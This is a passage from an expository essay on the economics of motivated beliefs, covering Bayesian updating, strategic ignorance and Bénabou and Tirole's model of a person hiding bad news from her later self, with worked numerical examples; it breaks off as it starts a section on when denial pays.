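# Motivated beliefs in economics: the Bénabou–Tirole account, its formal extensions and its rivals

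## Bayesian updating, and what it means to distort a belief in a preferred direction

Motivated beliefs are those that people hold partly because they would like them to be true, or because holding them is useful. A patient may be sure that a worrying symptom is harmless, and a student may overrate her own talent and work harder as a result. Psychologists have long studied such beliefs, and economists have modelled them since at least the early 1980s. Roland Bénabou of Princeton University and Jean Tirole of the Toulouse School of Economics are among the economists who have done most to shape the subject. *Mindful Economics* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2016) treats beliefs much like other goods, in that people benefit from holding them but are worse off when a false belief leads to a bad decision.

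People can hold false beliefs for reasons unrelated to what they want to believe. They make honest mistakes, and they also reach false conclusions by reasoning well from poor evidence. To identify motivated beliefs, economists therefore need a standard for what a person should have concluded from the evidence they had, and they usually use Bayes' rule.

### Bayes' rule

The prior is the probability a person gives a claim before receiving a piece of evidence, and the posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. Bayes' rule connects the two, and it is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

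posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The evidence supports the claim if the ratio is above 1 and counts against it if the ratio is below 1.

The University of Dundee's teaching example *Doping posterior odds* concerns an athlete who fails a drug test. Two percent of athletes dope, so the prior odds are 1 to 49. A positive result is 19 times as likely from an athlete who dopes as from a clean one. The posterior odds of doping are therefore 19 to 49, a probability of 19/68, or about 28 percent. The positive result is strong evidence of doping, but the athlete is still probably clean.

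Counting athletes makes this less strange. Suppose the test flags 95 percent of dopers and 5 percent of clean athletes, which gives the ratio of 19. Of 10,000 athletes, 200 dope, and 190 of those test positive. But 490 of the 9,800 clean athletes also test positive, so only 190 of the 680 positive results come from dopers.

Bayes' rule specifies how to get from a prior to a posterior, but not where the prior should come from. A coach who thinks half of all athletes dope would put the probability at 95 percent after seeing the same result, without any error in updating. A person who seems to be distorting the evidence may therefore simply have started with a different prior.

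### Why information cannot hurt a standard decision maker

In standard economic theory, free information is never harmful. It may lead to a better choice, and if it does not, the decision maker can ignore it.

Suppose a cook is thinking of opening a restaurant. She will gain 60 if the town likes her food and lose 40 if it does not, and she thinks the two are equally likely. If she opens without knowing more, her expected gain is 10. If she can first find out for free what the town likes, she will open only when the answer is favourable, and her expected gain rises to 30. The information is worth 20 to her. Had it been incapable of changing her decision, it would have been worth nothing, but it could not have been worth less than nothing. In general, for actions a, payoffs u and a signal S:

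E[ max over a of E(u(a) | S) ] ≥ max over a of E[u(a)]

The left side is the average payoff when she picks the best action after each possible signal. The right side is the payoff from the best single action chosen in advance, which she could still choose after any signal.

This result assumes that the person cares about beliefs only as a guide to action, so that bad news is not painful in itself. It also assumes that the person who acts on the news wants the same things as the person who receives it. Models of motivated belief generally relax at least one of these assumptions, and information can then be harmful.

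Real people do turn down free information. Bénabou (2015), in *The Economics of Motivated Beliefs*, describes research by Emily Oster and colleagues on Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disorder. The researchers followed 700 people who had a parent with the gene and had not taken the fully accurate genetic test. Even among those whose symptoms implied a 99 percent chance of disease, fewer than 5 percent ever took it. Their average estimate of their own risk stayed close to 40 percent as their symptoms worsened. Price and privacy do not readily explain the refusals, since the test is cheap or free and people can take it anonymously.

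### Why a Bayesian cannot expect to be persuaded

Bayes' rule also implies that the average of a person's possible posteriors, weighted by how likely each one is, must equal the prior. In the doping example, 6.8 percent of tests come back positive and raise the probability of doping to 28 percent. The other 93.2 percent come back negative and lower it to about 0.1 percent. The weighted average is 2 percent, the same as the prior.

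Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020) write in *Information Validates the Prior* that people cannot expect information to move their beliefs systematically in any particular direction. Someone who could foresee such a move would already have reason to make it. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (2025) offers a similar intuition that merely thinking about what the evidence might be adds no information, so it should not change the prior.

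The essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* illustrates a breach of the rule with the witch trials that the confessor Spee witnessed. If an accused woman fled, her accusers took it as proof of guilt. If she stayed, they concluded that the devil had held her back. A Bayesian's confidence could not rise in both cases, because if fleeing is evidence of guilt, staying must be evidence of innocence, however weak.

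However, the rule restricts only the average. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a judge who thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a defendant is guilty, and a prosecutor who can choose the kind of investigation but must report the result honestly. Under the prosecutor's best design, the judge becomes certain of innocence 40 percent of the time and raises her probability of guilt to 50 percent the other 60 percent. The average is still 30 percent, but the judge becomes more suspicious more often than not, even though she knows what the prosecutor is doing. Likewise, most members of a perfectly Bayesian population can come to think better of themselves, as long as the rest revise downwards by enough to compensate, so counting optimists is a poor test for bias.

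### Directional distortion and its lookalikes

A directional distortion is a shift of the posterior away from the Bayesian one, towards the conclusion the person prefers. To find one, a researcher must know the person's prior and the strength of the evidence, calculate the Bayesian posterior, and compare it with what the person believes. If preference is the cause, someone with the same prior and evidence but the opposite preference should err in the opposite direction.

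Unlike distortion in a preferred direction, random errors in reading evidence tend to cancel out, because they make a person sometimes too hopeful and sometimes too gloomy.

Other errors are systematic but have nothing to do with what anyone wants. Benjamin (2018), in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, describes them by adding two exponents to Bayes' rule:

posterior odds = (likelihood ratio)^c × (prior odds)^d

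A Bayesian has c = d = 1. When d is below 1, the person gives too little weight to the prior, an error known as base-rate neglect. When d = 0, someone who hears of the failed drug test ignores how rare doping is and puts the probability of doping at 95 percent instead of 28. The athlete's mother and a rival would both make this mistake, even though it leads the mother away from what she wants to believe.

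When c is below 1, the person draws too weak a conclusion from the evidence. In an example Benjamin cites from the psychologist Ward Edwards, one urn holds 70 percent red chips and 30 percent blue, and another holds the reverse. Someone picks an urn at random and draws eight red chips and four blue. Most people put the chance that it is the mostly red urn at 70 or 80 percent, but the correct answer is 97 percent. Benjamin's review of many such experiments finds that people typically underweight both the evidence and the prior, even when they have no stake in the answer. A weak response to bad news is therefore not in itself a sign of motivation. It is more useful to compare that response with the response to equally strong good news, but experiments on this have given conflicting results.

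Confirmation bias is harder to separate from motivated belief. In Benjamin's terms, a person with confirmation bias has a higher c for evidence that agrees with what they already think, while a person with a directional distortion has a higher c for good news. The two usually look alike because people who think well of themselves find good news both pleasant and confirming.

Bénabou and Tirole get around this by considering someone who is insecure about their skill, looks or health and receives ambiguous feedback. Confirmation bias would lead this person to read the feedback as support for their low opinion of themselves, whereas a desire to protect their self-esteem would lead them to read it favorably.

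Suppose a person receives one favourable remark with a likelihood ratio of 2 and one unfavourable remark with a ratio of 1/2. A Bayesian would not change their belief. Suppose a biased person instead gives full weight to one remark and discounts the other by setting c = 1/2.

| Initial belief in one's own ability | Bayesian | Confirmation bias | Protecting self-esteem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% (confident) | 75% | 81% | 81% |
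| 25% (insecure) | 25% | 19% | 32% |

A confident person responds the same way under either bias, so only an insecure person's response shows which one is operating. According to Bénabou and Tirole, the great majority of people respond self-protectively, and the opposite response is rare outside clinical depression.

They accept that confirmation bias is common when people judge external facts, but suggest that it may often be motivated there too, since people think better of their own judgement when they are proved right. This is plausible, but it means the test works best for beliefs about oneself. On a question like the effect of a tax, a wish to have been right would be hard to tell apart from a mechanical preference for familiar conclusions.

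### Kunda's two kinds of motive

The word "directional" comes from psychology. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguished between reasoning affected by an accuracy motive, the desire to reach the right conclusion whatever it may be, and reasoning affected by a directional motive, the desire to reach a particular conclusion.

Experimenters usually create accuracy motives by giving subjects more reason to avoid mistakes, but no more reason to prefer any one answer. In a study by Philip Tetlock that Kunda reviews, subjects read evidence from a simulated murder trial. Those told beforehand that they would have to justify their verdicts were less swayed by the evidence they read first. Telling subjects only after they had read the evidence made no difference, which suggests that the motive changed how they took the evidence in. Accuracy motives do not correct the biases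 of people who lack a better method, and in one experiment subjects who expected to justify their predictions gave more weight to irrelevant information, apparently because they were thinking harder about all the information.

Directional motives work differently. Kunda argued that people cannot believe something just because they want to. They try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and they give up the conclusion if they cannot. A student who hopes to do well at university may search her memory for past successes, find plenty, and add a theory about why her personality suits academic work. She does not notice that a different wish would have led her to different memories. Psychologists call her impression that the search was fair an "illusion of objectivity".

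If Kunda is right, people should distort their beliefs most when the evidence is open to several readings, and less as the evidence becomes harder to explain away. Kunda's account also implies that a well-argued belief may still be motivated.

Kunda was partly answering critics who, in the 1970s, had reinterpreted the existing experiments without reference to motives. They argued that people might draw flattering conclusions simply because their prior beliefs made those conclusions more plausible. The conclusions alone could not show whether a motive was involved, so Kunda looked for the mental processes through which one could operate. Economists now have a version of the same argument, centred on Bayes' rule.

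### The demand for beliefs and the supply of them

Bénabou divides the economic problem into why a person would gain from holding a belief (the demand side) and how the mind comes to hold it (the supply side).

One source of demand for motivated beliefs is present bias, the extra weight people give to immediate burdens and benefits. Economists represent it with a number β below 1, so that a burden that looks like c in advance feels like c/β when the time comes. If β is 0.6, an evening of study that looks like a burden of 6 in advance will feel like 10 on the night. A student who expects a benefit of 8 will plan to study and then not do it, but one who has talked herself into expecting 11 will study.

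Another source is anticipatory utility, the pleasure or distress people feel now when they think about the future. A person at risk of a serious illness feels dread long before any symptoms appear, and a lower estimate of the risk brings relief today, regardless of how it affects their decisions.

Bénabou and Tirole also mention that inflated beliefs can have a social use, since people convinced of their own talent or honesty may find it easier to convince others.

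On the supply side, Bénabou and Tirole describe several strategies for holding on to a belief in the face of contrary evidence. People can avoid finding out the truth, as most of those at risk of Huntington's disease do. If bad news arrives anyway, they can misread it, explain it away or forget it. They can also produce reassuring evidence themselves, as when someone with worrying symptoms takes on a strenuous activity partly to prove that nothing is wrong. This strategy, known as self-signalling, works only if the person later treats the activity as impartial evidence about their health and overlooks why they undertook it.

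### Three markers of motivated belief

Bénabou and Tirole list three features that set motivated beliefs apart from mechanical errors of reasoning.

1. **They are directed towards an end.** The end is not always a flattering self-image. A student who needs to train hard for her next exam may do better to think that she passed the last one by luck, and in that case the useful distortion is downwards. A theory of motivated belief therefore has to specify what the belief is for before anyone looks at the data, or it could explain an error in either direction.

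2. **Intelligence does not protect against them.** If an error comes from limited reasoning ability, people who reason better should make it less often. Motivated errors need not follow this pattern, because a clever person is also better at constructing the justifications that Kunda described. Bénabou and Tirole cite evidence that able people are sometimes more prone to them on politically charged questions, though sceptics read that evidence differently.

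3. **People resist challenges to them emotionally.** Contradicting someone's religion, politics or sense of their own decency often provokes anger. A Bayesian would welcome the extra data, and so would a poor reasoner with nothing to protect. Someone who already has too much to think about might decline to hear more, but without hostility. This is probably the weakest marker on its own, since people also get angry when they suspect that a critic is dishonest or is insulting them, and neither reaction requires a distorted belief.

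Economists who accept that people distort beliefs in this way still disagree about how they do it. In Bénabou and Tirole's account, a person hides bad news from a later self, who partly sees through the concealment. In some models without concealment, people choose what to believe and suffer from the resulting mistakes. In others, they update by a rule that gives extra weight to the outcomes they like. Sceptics question whether there is much to explain, because ordinary Bayesian updating from different priors and private information can produce many of the same patterns. The disagreement matters in practice because these views can lead to different conclusions about how people will respond to bad news, what they will remember of it, whether higher stakes will change their beliefs, and whether self-deception makes them better off.

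## Bénabou and Tirole's first model: hiding bad news from one's later self

In *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (2002), Bénabou and Tirole wanted to explain how people who reason well can still deceive themselves. They treat one person at two dates as two players in a game. Self 0 is the person when the news arrives, and Self 1 is the same person later, when she acts on what she remembers. Self 0 can make bad news harder to remember. Although Self 1 cannot recover forgotten news, she knows that she tends to forget bad news, so she does not fully trust her pleasant memories.

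Splitting the person in this way avoids an old paradox. Sartre argued that a self-deceiver would have to know and not know the same thing. In the model, the person knows it at the earlier date but no longer knows it at the later one.

### Why people want self-confidence

Bénabou and Tirole give three reasons why someone might prefer a flattering view of herself to an accurate one. A good self-image may be pleasant in itself (its consumption value), it may help her convince other people of her talent (its signalling value), and it may help her take on hard projects and stick with them (its motivation value).

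Bénabou and Tirole concentrate on motivation, partly because the pleasure explanation is so flexible. If people enjoy certain beliefs about themselves, a theorist has to decide which beliefs those are, and one person may want to feel compassionate while another is proud of being ruthless. The theorist must also decide how enjoyment rises with self-image, since people avoid feedback under some assumptions and seek it under others. The motivational value of self-confidence follows from present bias, for which there is separate evidence. This motivational value also explains why people prefer self-confident colleagues and employees, even those whose happiness they don't care about.

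Suppose that a project costs effort c now and succeeds later with probability θ, which stands for the person's ability. Success is worth V, and δ is the ordinary discount factor for a delay of one period. When the time comes, present bias leads her to work only if

expected θ > c / (βδV)

Beforehand, she would have wanted to work whenever

expected θ > c / (δV)

With β = 0.6, δ = 1, V = 1 and an effort cost of 0.3, she will work only if she puts her chance of success above 50 percent, although she earlier wanted to work at anything above 30 percent. If her estimate falls between 30 and 50 percent, enough extra confidence would get her to work.

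### Choosing not to know

One way to protect confidence is to avoid finding out the truth. Carrillo and Mariotti's *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device* (2000) had already shown that a person with present bias may do this even when information is free. In their model, someone repeatedly decides whether to consume a good that may harm her later. Once she holds certain beliefs about the harm, she stops learning about it, because a further discovery might weaken her resolve. Every equilibrium with this strategic ignorance leaves all of her successive selves better off than complete learning would.

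A numerical example from *Information Nudges and Self-Control* (Mariotti, Schweizer and colleagues, 2022) makes the reason clearer. A person can consume something at two dates. Each time she does, she gains 1 immediately and, with probability θ, suffers a harm of 3 two periods later. Her β is 1/2 and she does not otherwise discount the future. At the moment of choice the harm feels like 1.5, so she abstains only if she thinks the risk is above 2/3. At the first date, however, she prefers never consuming to consuming at both dates if the risk is above 1/2. If the risk is between 1/2 and 2/3, she therefore consumes both times, although she would have been better off abstaining.

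Now suppose the risk is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.4 and 1. If she learns nothing more, she uses the average of 0.7 and abstains, for a payoff of 0. If she learns the exact risk, she will consume whenever it is below 2/3. This happens 44 percent of the time, and in most of those cases she is in the trap. Her expected payoff falls to about −0.04, so she does better not to learn the risk.

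She would do better still with a warning that told her only whether the risk was above 1/2. If it was, she would assume an average risk of 0.75 and abstain. If it wasn't, she would consume with good reason. Her expected payoff would be about +0.03. Mariotti and colleagues show that, for any distribution of risks, some warning with a single cut-off is the best available, though the cut-off may have to be higher to keep the warning credible.

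People also avoid information for less admirable reasons. *Strategic self-ignorance* describes an experiment with restaurant-style meals in which 58 percent of subjects ignored free calorie information. Those at risk then ate significantly more. These subjects seem to have used ignorance as an excuse to indulge, whereas Carrillo and Mariotti's consumer uses it to hold back. Turning down free information therefore doesn't by itself show a person's motive.

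Bénabou and Tirole apply the argument to information about one's own ability. The project again has an effort cost of 0.3, and the person again has a β of 0.6. Her chance of success is either 40 or 80 percent, with equal probability. If she remains uninformed, she estimates 60 percent and works. If she learns that it is 80 percent, she works anyway. If she learns that it is 40 percent, she gives up a project worth 0.1 to her earlier self. The information can therefore only hurt her. If the possibilities were 20 and 100 percent, her estimate would still be 60 percent, but bad news would save her from a project worth −0.1. Learning one's ability is thus worthwhile only if the danger of overconfidence outweighs the danger of losing motivation.

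In the model, if someone would refuse free information to protect her confidence, so would anyone who starts with more confidence (in the sense that her prior makes higher abilities relatively more likely), because the more confident person has more to lose. Someone whose confidence is already too low for her to work has nothing to lose, and may seek feedback in the hope that it will raise her confidence.

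The same reasoning can explain self-handicapping, in which people deliberately damage their own performance. Someone who drinks the night before an exam will probably do worse, but she will then learn little about her ability from a bad mark. People with a stronger present bias have more reason to do this. When handicapping has drawbacks of its own, initial confidence could make people more or less likely to do it, because confident people have more to lose from bad news but are also less likely to receive it. According to Bénabou and Tirole, psychologists have not settled whether high or low self-esteem makes people more defensive, and the model gives a reason why experiments might produce conflicting results.

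### The memory game

Strategic ignorance requires a decision before the news arrives. But criticism often arrives unasked, and the person has to decide afterwards what to do with it. The memory game models this second situation.

Suppose a researcher has presented a paper at a seminar. With probability 1−q, a respected colleague tells her that the paper is weak, and with probability q she hears no such criticism. Her chance of publishing the paper in a good journal is θL if she received the bad news and θH, which is higher, if she did not. A month later she must decide whether to revise it. At the seminar she does not know how much effort c this will take, since it depends on how busy and tired she is by then.

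Self 0 can influence λ, the probability that Self 1 will remember the bad news. She can lower it without being able to delete a memory at will, for example by dwelling on the one friendly comment, avoiding the colleague, or looking for reasons to think that he has poor taste or a grudge. She might also start a quarrel that distracts her from the details of what he said. Bénabou and Tirole add that the model would work even if people could strengthen memories but not weaken them, because it requires only that good and bad news can have different chances of coming to mind.

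Memory has a natural rate of recall, and moving away from it has a cost, M(λ). For example, avoiding the colleague may mean missing useful seminars, and drinking to forget is harmful in itself. Memories can be lost but not invented, so a researcher who received no bad news will never remember any.

#### What Self 1 makes of a clear memory

If Self 1 remembers the criticism, she knows that it happened and puts her chance of success at θL. If nothing bad comes to mind, there are two possible explanations. Either there was no bad news, which has probability q, or there was bad news and she has lost it, which has probability (1−q)(1−λ). By Bayes' rule, the probability that there really was no bad news is

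r = q / (q + (1−q)(1−λ))

This is the reliability of a clear memory. Self 1's estimate of her chance of success is then

θ(r) = rθH + (1−r)θL

If she always remembers bad news (λ = 1), r is 1 and she can trust a clear memory completely. If she never remembers it (λ = 0), r is q, and a clear memory leaves her estimate unchanged from before the seminar.

Bénabou and Tirole use the term metacognition for this awareness of one's own selective memory. Charles Darwin, whom they quote, noticed that he forgot facts that contradicted his theories more easily than facts that supported them, so he made it a rule to write the contradictory ones down at once.

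One objection is that Self 1 could work out what happened from her memory of trying to forget. If she remembers crossing the street to avoid a colleague, she should be able to guess why. Bénabou and Tirole reply that people also have other reasons for doing the things that help them forget. Self 1 may remember that she drank a lot of wine after the seminar, but not how much she had wanted the wine for its own sake, so her behaviour is only a weak clue. This reply is more convincing for wine and distraction than for tearing up a letter, which has few other explanations.

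#### What Self 0 gains and loses

When bad news arrives, Self 0 compares what will happen if Self 1 remembers it with what will happen if she forgets it. If success is worth 1 and there is no ordinary discounting (δ = 1), Self 1 will do the revision when its cost, c, is below β times her estimated probability of success. She therefore works when c is below βθL if she remembers the news, and when c is below βθ(r), which is higher, if she forgets it. Self 0, who knows the truth, would like her to work whenever c is below θL.

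Forgetting therefore makes Self 1 work in some cases where c lies between βθL and θL, when the revision is worthwhile but she would have put it off. This is the gain from confidence. If θ(r) is high enough, forgetting also makes her work when c lies between θL and βθ(r), where even Self 0 would want her to drop the paper. This is the loss from overconfidence. A stronger present bias (a lower β) increases the gain, because there is more procrastination to overcome, and reduces the loss. The loss is also larger when Self 1 trusts her memory more.

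Writing U(forget) and U(remember) for Self 0's expected payoffs in the two cases, she chooses λ to maximise

λ U(remember) + (1−λ) U(forget) − M(λ)

An equilibrium is a pair of values, λ and r, such that λ is Self 0's best choice after bad news, given how far Self 1 trusts a clear memory, and r is the reliability that Bayes' rule implies, given λ. Self 1 is therefore right about how often Self 0 hides bad news.

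### A worked example

Let θL = 0.4, θH = 0.8 and q = 0.5, and suppose the cost of effort is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Repression is costless, so M(λ) = 0 throughout.

If Self 0 could freely choose Self 1's estimate after bad news, she would set it at 0.4/β. She wants Self 1 to work whenever c is below 0.4, but Self 1 works when c is below β times her estimate. With β = 0.75, the ideal estimate is 0.533, which is above the true value of 0.4 and exactly offsets Self 1's tendency to put off work.

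Self 0 can only let Self 1 remember the news, which gives an estimate of 0.4, or hide it, which gives θ(r). Because all effort costs are equally likely, her loss rises with the square of the estimate's distance from the ideal, so she prefers whichever estimate is closer. Remembering gives an estimate 0.133 below the ideal, and the table compares this with hiding the news.

| What Self 1 expects of Self 0 | Reliability of a clear memory (r) | Estimate if the news is hidden | Distance from ideal | Self 0's best choice |
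|---|---|---|---|---|
| She always records bad news (λ = 1) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.267 too high | Record it |
| She records it half the time (λ = 0.5) | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.133 too high | Either |
| She never records it (λ = 0) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.067 too high | Hide it |

All three rows are equilibria, because in each one Self 0 is willing to do what Self 1 expects of her.

In the honest row, if Self 1 trusts her memory completely, hiding the bad news would make her believe that she had an 80 percent chance of success, and she would work at any cost up to 0.6. For Self 0, the extra work would be a gain of 0.005 at costs between 0.3 and 0.4 but a loss of 0.020 at costs between 0.4 and 0.6, so she would rather be honest. (Both figures omit a common factor of β.)

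In the bottom row, Self 1 knows that she can't infer anything from having no memory of bad news. Hiding the news therefore raises her estimate only to 60 percent, and she works at costs up to 0.45. The gain is still 0.005, but the loss from overconfidence is now only about 0.001, so Self 0 hides the news.

The more a person censors bad news, the less she trusts her good memories, which makes censoring safer. Honesty also reinforces itself, because self-deception is riskier for a person who trusts her memory. The middle equilibrium looks fragile. If Self 1 expected slightly more honesty than 50 percent, Self 0 would prefer to be entirely honest, and if Self 1 expected slightly less, Self 0 would prefer to hide all bad news.

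The same comparison gives the range of β for which each pattern can last:

- **Honesty** requires that an estimate of 0.8 be at least as far from the ideal as 0.4 is. This holds when 0.4/β is no more than 0.6, or β is at least 0.667.
- **Full repression** requires that an estimate of 0.6 be at least as close to the ideal as 0.4 is. This holds when 0.4/β is at least 0.5, or β is at most 0.8.

Below 0.667 the person needs so much encouragement that she would hide bad news even from a completely trusting Self 1. Above 0.8 she needs so little that hiding bad news would make even a suspicious Self 1 too confident, so she doesn't hide it. Between the two thresholds, hiding the news, not hiding it and partially repressing it can all last.

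In the partial-repression equilibrium, a person with more self-control (a higher β) forgets bad news more often, which may seem odd. She recalls it 83 percent of the time at β = 0.7 but only 50 percent at β = 0.75. This happens because Self 0 must be indifferent between hiding and recording the news. With a higher β she has more to fear from overconfidence, so she is indifferent only if Self 1 is more suspicious, which requires more censoring.

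Bénabou and Tirole (2001), in *Self-Knowledge and Self-Regulation*, a less technical companion to the article, predict that people with a stronger present bias will have more selective memories. The example supports this when people well below 0.667 are compared with people well above 0.8. Between those values it gives no firm prediction, since two people with identical preferences and identical news may handle the news in opposite ways. Bénabou and Tirole regard this as a strength because it explains how a person can be stuck in a habit of denial. They are agnostic about whether people can coordinate with their later selves on a better pattern. The model is therefore harder to test, since almost any amount of forgetting in this range is consistent with some equilibrium or with a mixture of equilibria across people.

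#### When repression has a cost

Bénabou and Tirole also work out a case in which remembering is free but forgetting is not. The cost is

M(λ) = a(1 − ln λ)

where a measures how hard it is to forget. The cost grows without limit as λ approaches 0, so nobody can be certain of forgetting anything.

With β = 0.75 and the example's other numbers unchanged, honesty remains an equilibrium for any value of a. In the most repressive equilibrium, recall is zero (λ = 0) when forgetting is free and rises gradually to about 29 percent as a rises to roughly 0.0005. Beyond that point, the only equilibrium is to remember everything. A tiny increase in the cost of forgetting can thus move a person from forgetting most bad news to forgetting none. In practice, a small change in circumstances, such as a new colleague who keeps bringing up the criticism, might have a large effect on what someone believes about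 herself.

### In what sense this person is Bayesian

Self 1 reasons correctly from what she remembers. Suppose the researcher is in the full-repression equilibrium and has forgotten her colleague's criticism. She puts her chance of success at 60 percent, which is exactly right given what she can now remember and what she knows about her own memory. An observer who had been at the seminar would say that she was overrating herself, because the right estimate given everything she was ever told is 40 percent.

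Whether her belief counts as a directional distortion therefore depends on which evidence a researcher compares it with. Her posterior is shifted in the direction that suits her relative to the news she received, but not relative to the news she remembers. Bénabou and Tirole describe each self as both Bayesian and optimising, and the person as a whole as neither.

Metacognition also limits how far she can fool herself on average. In the full-repression equilibrium her estimate is 60 percent whatever happens, which is 20 points too high after bad news and 20 points too low after good news. She loses the benefit of good news because she can never be sure it was real, much as a child learns little from parents who praise everything. Self 0 decides what to hide only after bad news has arrived, when it is too late to take this loss into account, so repression can be worth choosing in the moment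 and still not benefit her on average.

Bénabou and Tirole accept that real people may be less perceptive than the model assumes. Their main results still hold if people only partly allow for their selective memory, as long as they are not too naive. If Self 1 took every clear memory at face value, self-deception would be easy, but censoring and distrust would no longer reinforce each other.

#### How most people can overrate themselves

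In one survey that Bénabou and Tirole mention, 94 percent of college professors thought they were better than their average colleague. The memory game can produce a similar pattern among people who all use Bayes' rule correctly, so such results don't by themselves show irrationality, even though the errors seem to go only one way.

Suppose now that 80 of 100 people receive bad news and three-quarters of those 80 forget it. Abilities are 0.4 or 0.8, as before. The 60 people who forgot bad news and the 20 who never received any all have clear memories, so the reliability of a clear memory is 20/80, or 25 percent. Everyone with a clear memory therefore estimates her ability at 0.5.

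| Group | People | True ability | Own estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received bad news and forgot it | 60 | 0.4 | 0.5 | +0.1 |
| Received bad news and remember it | 20 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Received no bad news | 20 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.3 |

Sixty percent of these people overrate themselves by 0.1 and 20 percent underrate themselves by 0.3, so the errors cancel out. Yet average ability in the group is 0.48, so 80 percent think they are better than average. If repression is free, this outcome is an equilibrium when β is about 0.89.

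Bénabou and Tirole give a milder example in which two-thirds of people receive bad news and three-quarters of those forget it. Half of the population then overrate themselves, five-sixths think they are above average, and the third who are able underrate themselves.

Only the average error has to be zero, so a large majority in the model can be slightly overconfident as long as a minority are much too modest. Some people can also be accurate and discouraged, like the 20 who remember their bad news. Bénabou and Tirole compare them to the depressed subjects in some experiments, who judged themselves more realistically than other subjects did.

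Bénabou and Tirole point out that such survey results may reflect people presenting themselves well to the interviewer rather than selective memory. Self-ratings that were too high on average, not just too high for most people, would be better evidence against Bayesian reasoning, since the fully Bayesian version of the model rules them out.

#### Correct on average and confidently wrong

Metacognition keeps average beliefs in line with the truth, but it gives an individual limited protection. In Leung's (2026) *Memory Manipulation*, an outsider, such as an advertiser or a politician, influences which memories a Bayesian recalls. The Bayesian knows about this influence and corrects for it, so it cannot change his average belief.

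With few memories, the manipulation can backfire. Suppose a man is undecided about whether a product is good and has one memory, which has a 75 percent chance of pointing to the truth. An advertiser makes him 90 percent likely to recall the memory if it is favourable and only 30 percent likely if it is unfavourable. If he then recalls nothing, his confidence in the product should fall from 50 percent to 31 percent, because a favourable memory would probably have come to mind.

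With many memories, the result can be the reverse. The favourable memories he recalls keep adding up, while his allowance for those he has lost remains limited because he does not know how many there were. If the selection is strong enough, he can become almost certain of something false. In Leung's model an outsider does the manipulating, so it does not directly extend the game between Self 0 and Self 1. But it shows that a person can understand that his memory is selective, correct for this by Bayes' rule, and still become confident in a false belief.

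### Defensive pessimism

So far, ability and effort have been complements, meaning that effort achieves more for an able person, so a higher opinion of oneself is a reason to work harder. In other situations they are substitutes, and an able person can succeed with less effort. Someone who wants her later self to work will then prefer that self to have a low opinion of her ability.

This often happens when the reward is all or nothing, as with passing an exam or getting tenure. Suppose passing an exam is worth 1 and an evening of study has a disutility of 0.08. A strong student has a 90 percent chance of passing without the extra study and is certain to pass with it. A weak student's chance rises from 40 to 80 percent. The benefit of studying is therefore 0.1 for the strong student and 0.4 for the weak one. In advance, both want to study. But if β is 0.7, the strong student will value the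 benefit at only 0.07 on the night, and she won't study. If she could forget her earlier good marks, or put them down to luck, she would study.

Psychologists call this defensive pessimism. Bénabou and Tirole give other examples, such as a young researcher who plays down his achievements as he works towards tenure, and a dieter who has lost some weight but decides he looks fatter than ever. The memory game is the same as before, except that Self 0 wants to hide good news instead of bad.

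A related case arises when the pleasure comes first and the harm later. A smoker who wants to quit has a reason to exaggerate the dangers of smoking, because this will help him resist the next cigarette. Bénabou and Tirole note that Carrillo and Mariotti point to studies suggesting that most people do overestimate these dangers. In general, people want to overstate whatever makes the action they tend to neglect look more worthwhile. They may want to overstate their talent for a project, the difficulty of passing an exam, or the risk of disease from smoking.

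This gives the motivation theory a prediction that separates it from the simplest version of the pleasure theory. If people protect their self-image only because they enjoy it, they should do so equally whether effort and ability are complements or substitutes. If they do it for motivation, they should overrate their ability when the two are complements and underrate it when they are substitutes. An experimenter could test this by changing the reward scheme while keeping the task the same. The test is less decisive against other versions of the pleasure theory. Success is more pleasant when it is a surprise and failure hurts less when it is expected, so a person might lower her expectations purely to feel better later. The experimenter would therefore also need to check whether the pessimism appears when no work remains for it to motivate.

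## Emotional value, sunk stakes and identity

The optimism of people at risk of Huntington's disease is hard to explain as a way to stay motivated. It doesn't help them finish a difficult project, and it seems to distort important decisions. Bénabou reports that people who tested positive for the gene were more likely than those who tested negative to retire early, divorce or make big financial changes. Untested people whose symptoms implied a risk of 50 to 99 percent behaved much like people with no risk. They lost the chance to plan for the illness and probably gained relief from dread.

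In a lecture published in 2015, Bénabou covered such cases by adding anticipatory utility to the memory game. Self 1 now also lives with her expectations until she learns the truth, and pleasant expectations make the wait easier.

### The three periods

In period 0, the person learns whether the state of the world is good (H) or bad (L). The good state has a prior probability of q. She can respond to bad news with realism, which means recording it as bad, or with denial, which means forgetting it or recording it as good. In period 1 she decides, from what she remembers, whether to make an effort that costs c. In period 2 she receives her final welfare:

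final welfare = θe + φ

Here e is 1 if she made the effort and 0 if she didn't. The return to effort, θ, is θH in the good state and θL in the bad one. The last term, φ, covers everything that depends on the state but that she can no longer change, such as her genes or the value of a house she can't sell. (Bénabou also puts weights on the two parts, which only changes the units.)

Her anticipatory utility during period 1 equals s times her expected final welfare. The weight s is larger for outcomes that are often on her mind, and it grows with the length of the wait. With a discount factor δ and present bias β, Self 1 makes the effort if

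(s + δ) × expected θ > c/β

Setting s to 0 leaves only the motivation motive, and setting β to 1 leaves only the emotional one.

### How far Self 1 corrects for her memory

As before, λ is the probability that bad news is correctly remembered. If nothing bad comes to mind, Self 1 believes that the state is good with probability

r(λ) = q / (q + χ(1−q)(1−λ))

The new term is χ, the naivety parameter. When χ is 1, this is the formula from the first model, and she corrects fully for her selective memory. When χ is 0, r is always 1, and she takes every clear memory at face value. For values in between, she knows that her memory is selective but underestimates how selective. Suppose the two states are equally likely and she forgets half of all bad news. A clear memory should then make her 67 percent confident that the state is good, but she will be 80 percent confident if χ is 0.5 and certain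 if χ is 0.

### When denial pays

Suppose Self 1 will make the effort unless she remembers bad news. After receiving bad news, Self 0 can compare what will happen if Self 1 remembers it with what will happen if she forgets it.

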